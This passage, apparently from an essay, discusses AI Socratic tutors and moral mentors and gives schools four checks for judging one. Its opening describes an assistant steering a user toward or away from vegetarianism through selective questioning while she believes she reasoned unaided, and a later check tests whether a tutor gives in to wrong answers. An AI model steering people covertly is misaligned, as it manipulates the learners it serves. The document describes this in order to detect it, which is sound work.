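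Suppose a woman eats meat but believes it is wrong to cause animals unnecessary suffering. The assistant might ask how the animals she eats live, and whether anyone needs to eat them. This is close to the elenchus, and it has an advantage over Socrates' conversations because she has no audience and so less reason to grant something out of shame. But if her beliefs conflict, the contradiction doesn't show which one to give up. The assistant steers her towards vegetarianism if it questions only her diet and never asks whether her principle is too broad, and away from vegetarianism if it questions only the principle. Either way, she may think she reached the conclusion unaided.

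Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels took up the proposal in 2023 but suggested using several AI mentors instead of one, each trained in a different tradition of moral thought. This would make steering easier to notice, since users who know that a mentor is Stoic or Confucian can expect its questions to favor that tradition and can compare them with another mentor's. But users might choose only the mentors they agree with, and someone still has to decide which traditions to include. Both proposals are philosophical arguments, so experiments are needed to test whether such assistants improve anyone's moral reasoning.

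### Four things to check, in order

A school that is choosing a tutor should ask:

1. What should the learner learn?
2. Whose reasons do the questions test?
3. Can the learner be right against the tutor?
4. What can the learner do later without it?

What counts as success depends on the lesson's goal. If pupils should learn to write equations for problems about fences, the tutor may steer them, as long as it eventually explains what they can't work out. If they need a definition, it should give them one. If they are discussing whether voting should be compulsory, they should be able to finish on either side with better reasons than they started with. The school should write down the goal before trying the tutor, because after a pleasant conversation, almost any goal can seem to have been the intended one.

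A teacher can check whose reasons the tutor tests by reading ten conversations and marking each question as examining or steering. A question is examining if a different reply would have changed the direction of the conversation, and steering otherwise. In a maths lesson, the tutor should ask at least one examining question after a mistake, such as "How did you get that?", and use the reply in its next message. On a contested subject, most questions should be examining, and the tutor should also let the learner question the tutor's assumptions.

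The third check takes only a few minutes. For the yard with the gate, a teacher can enter 2*x* + 2*y* = 510, the correct equation rearranged. A tutor that insists on the version with −10 is matching an answer rather than following the reasoning. She can then insist on *x* + 2*y* = 500 to see whether the tutor gives in to a wrong answer. On compulsory voting, two teachers can defend opposite sides with arguments of similar quality. If the tutor challenges one six times and congratulates the other, it is steering students toward one side. The teachers can also include a fact that the tutor has overlooked and see whether the tutor changes its questions.

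The last check is to test the pupils some weeks later, without the tutor, on problems they haven't seen. The school should compare them with pupils who spent the same time on ordinary practice. If the subject is fallacies, the test should include as many good arguments as bad ones, so that a pupil who has merely learned to call everything a fallacy gets half of it wrong. On a contested subject, pupils can write the best objection to their own view and say which of their reasons it threatens. The results should include everyone who had access to the tutor, because it may help only the few pupils who keep using it.
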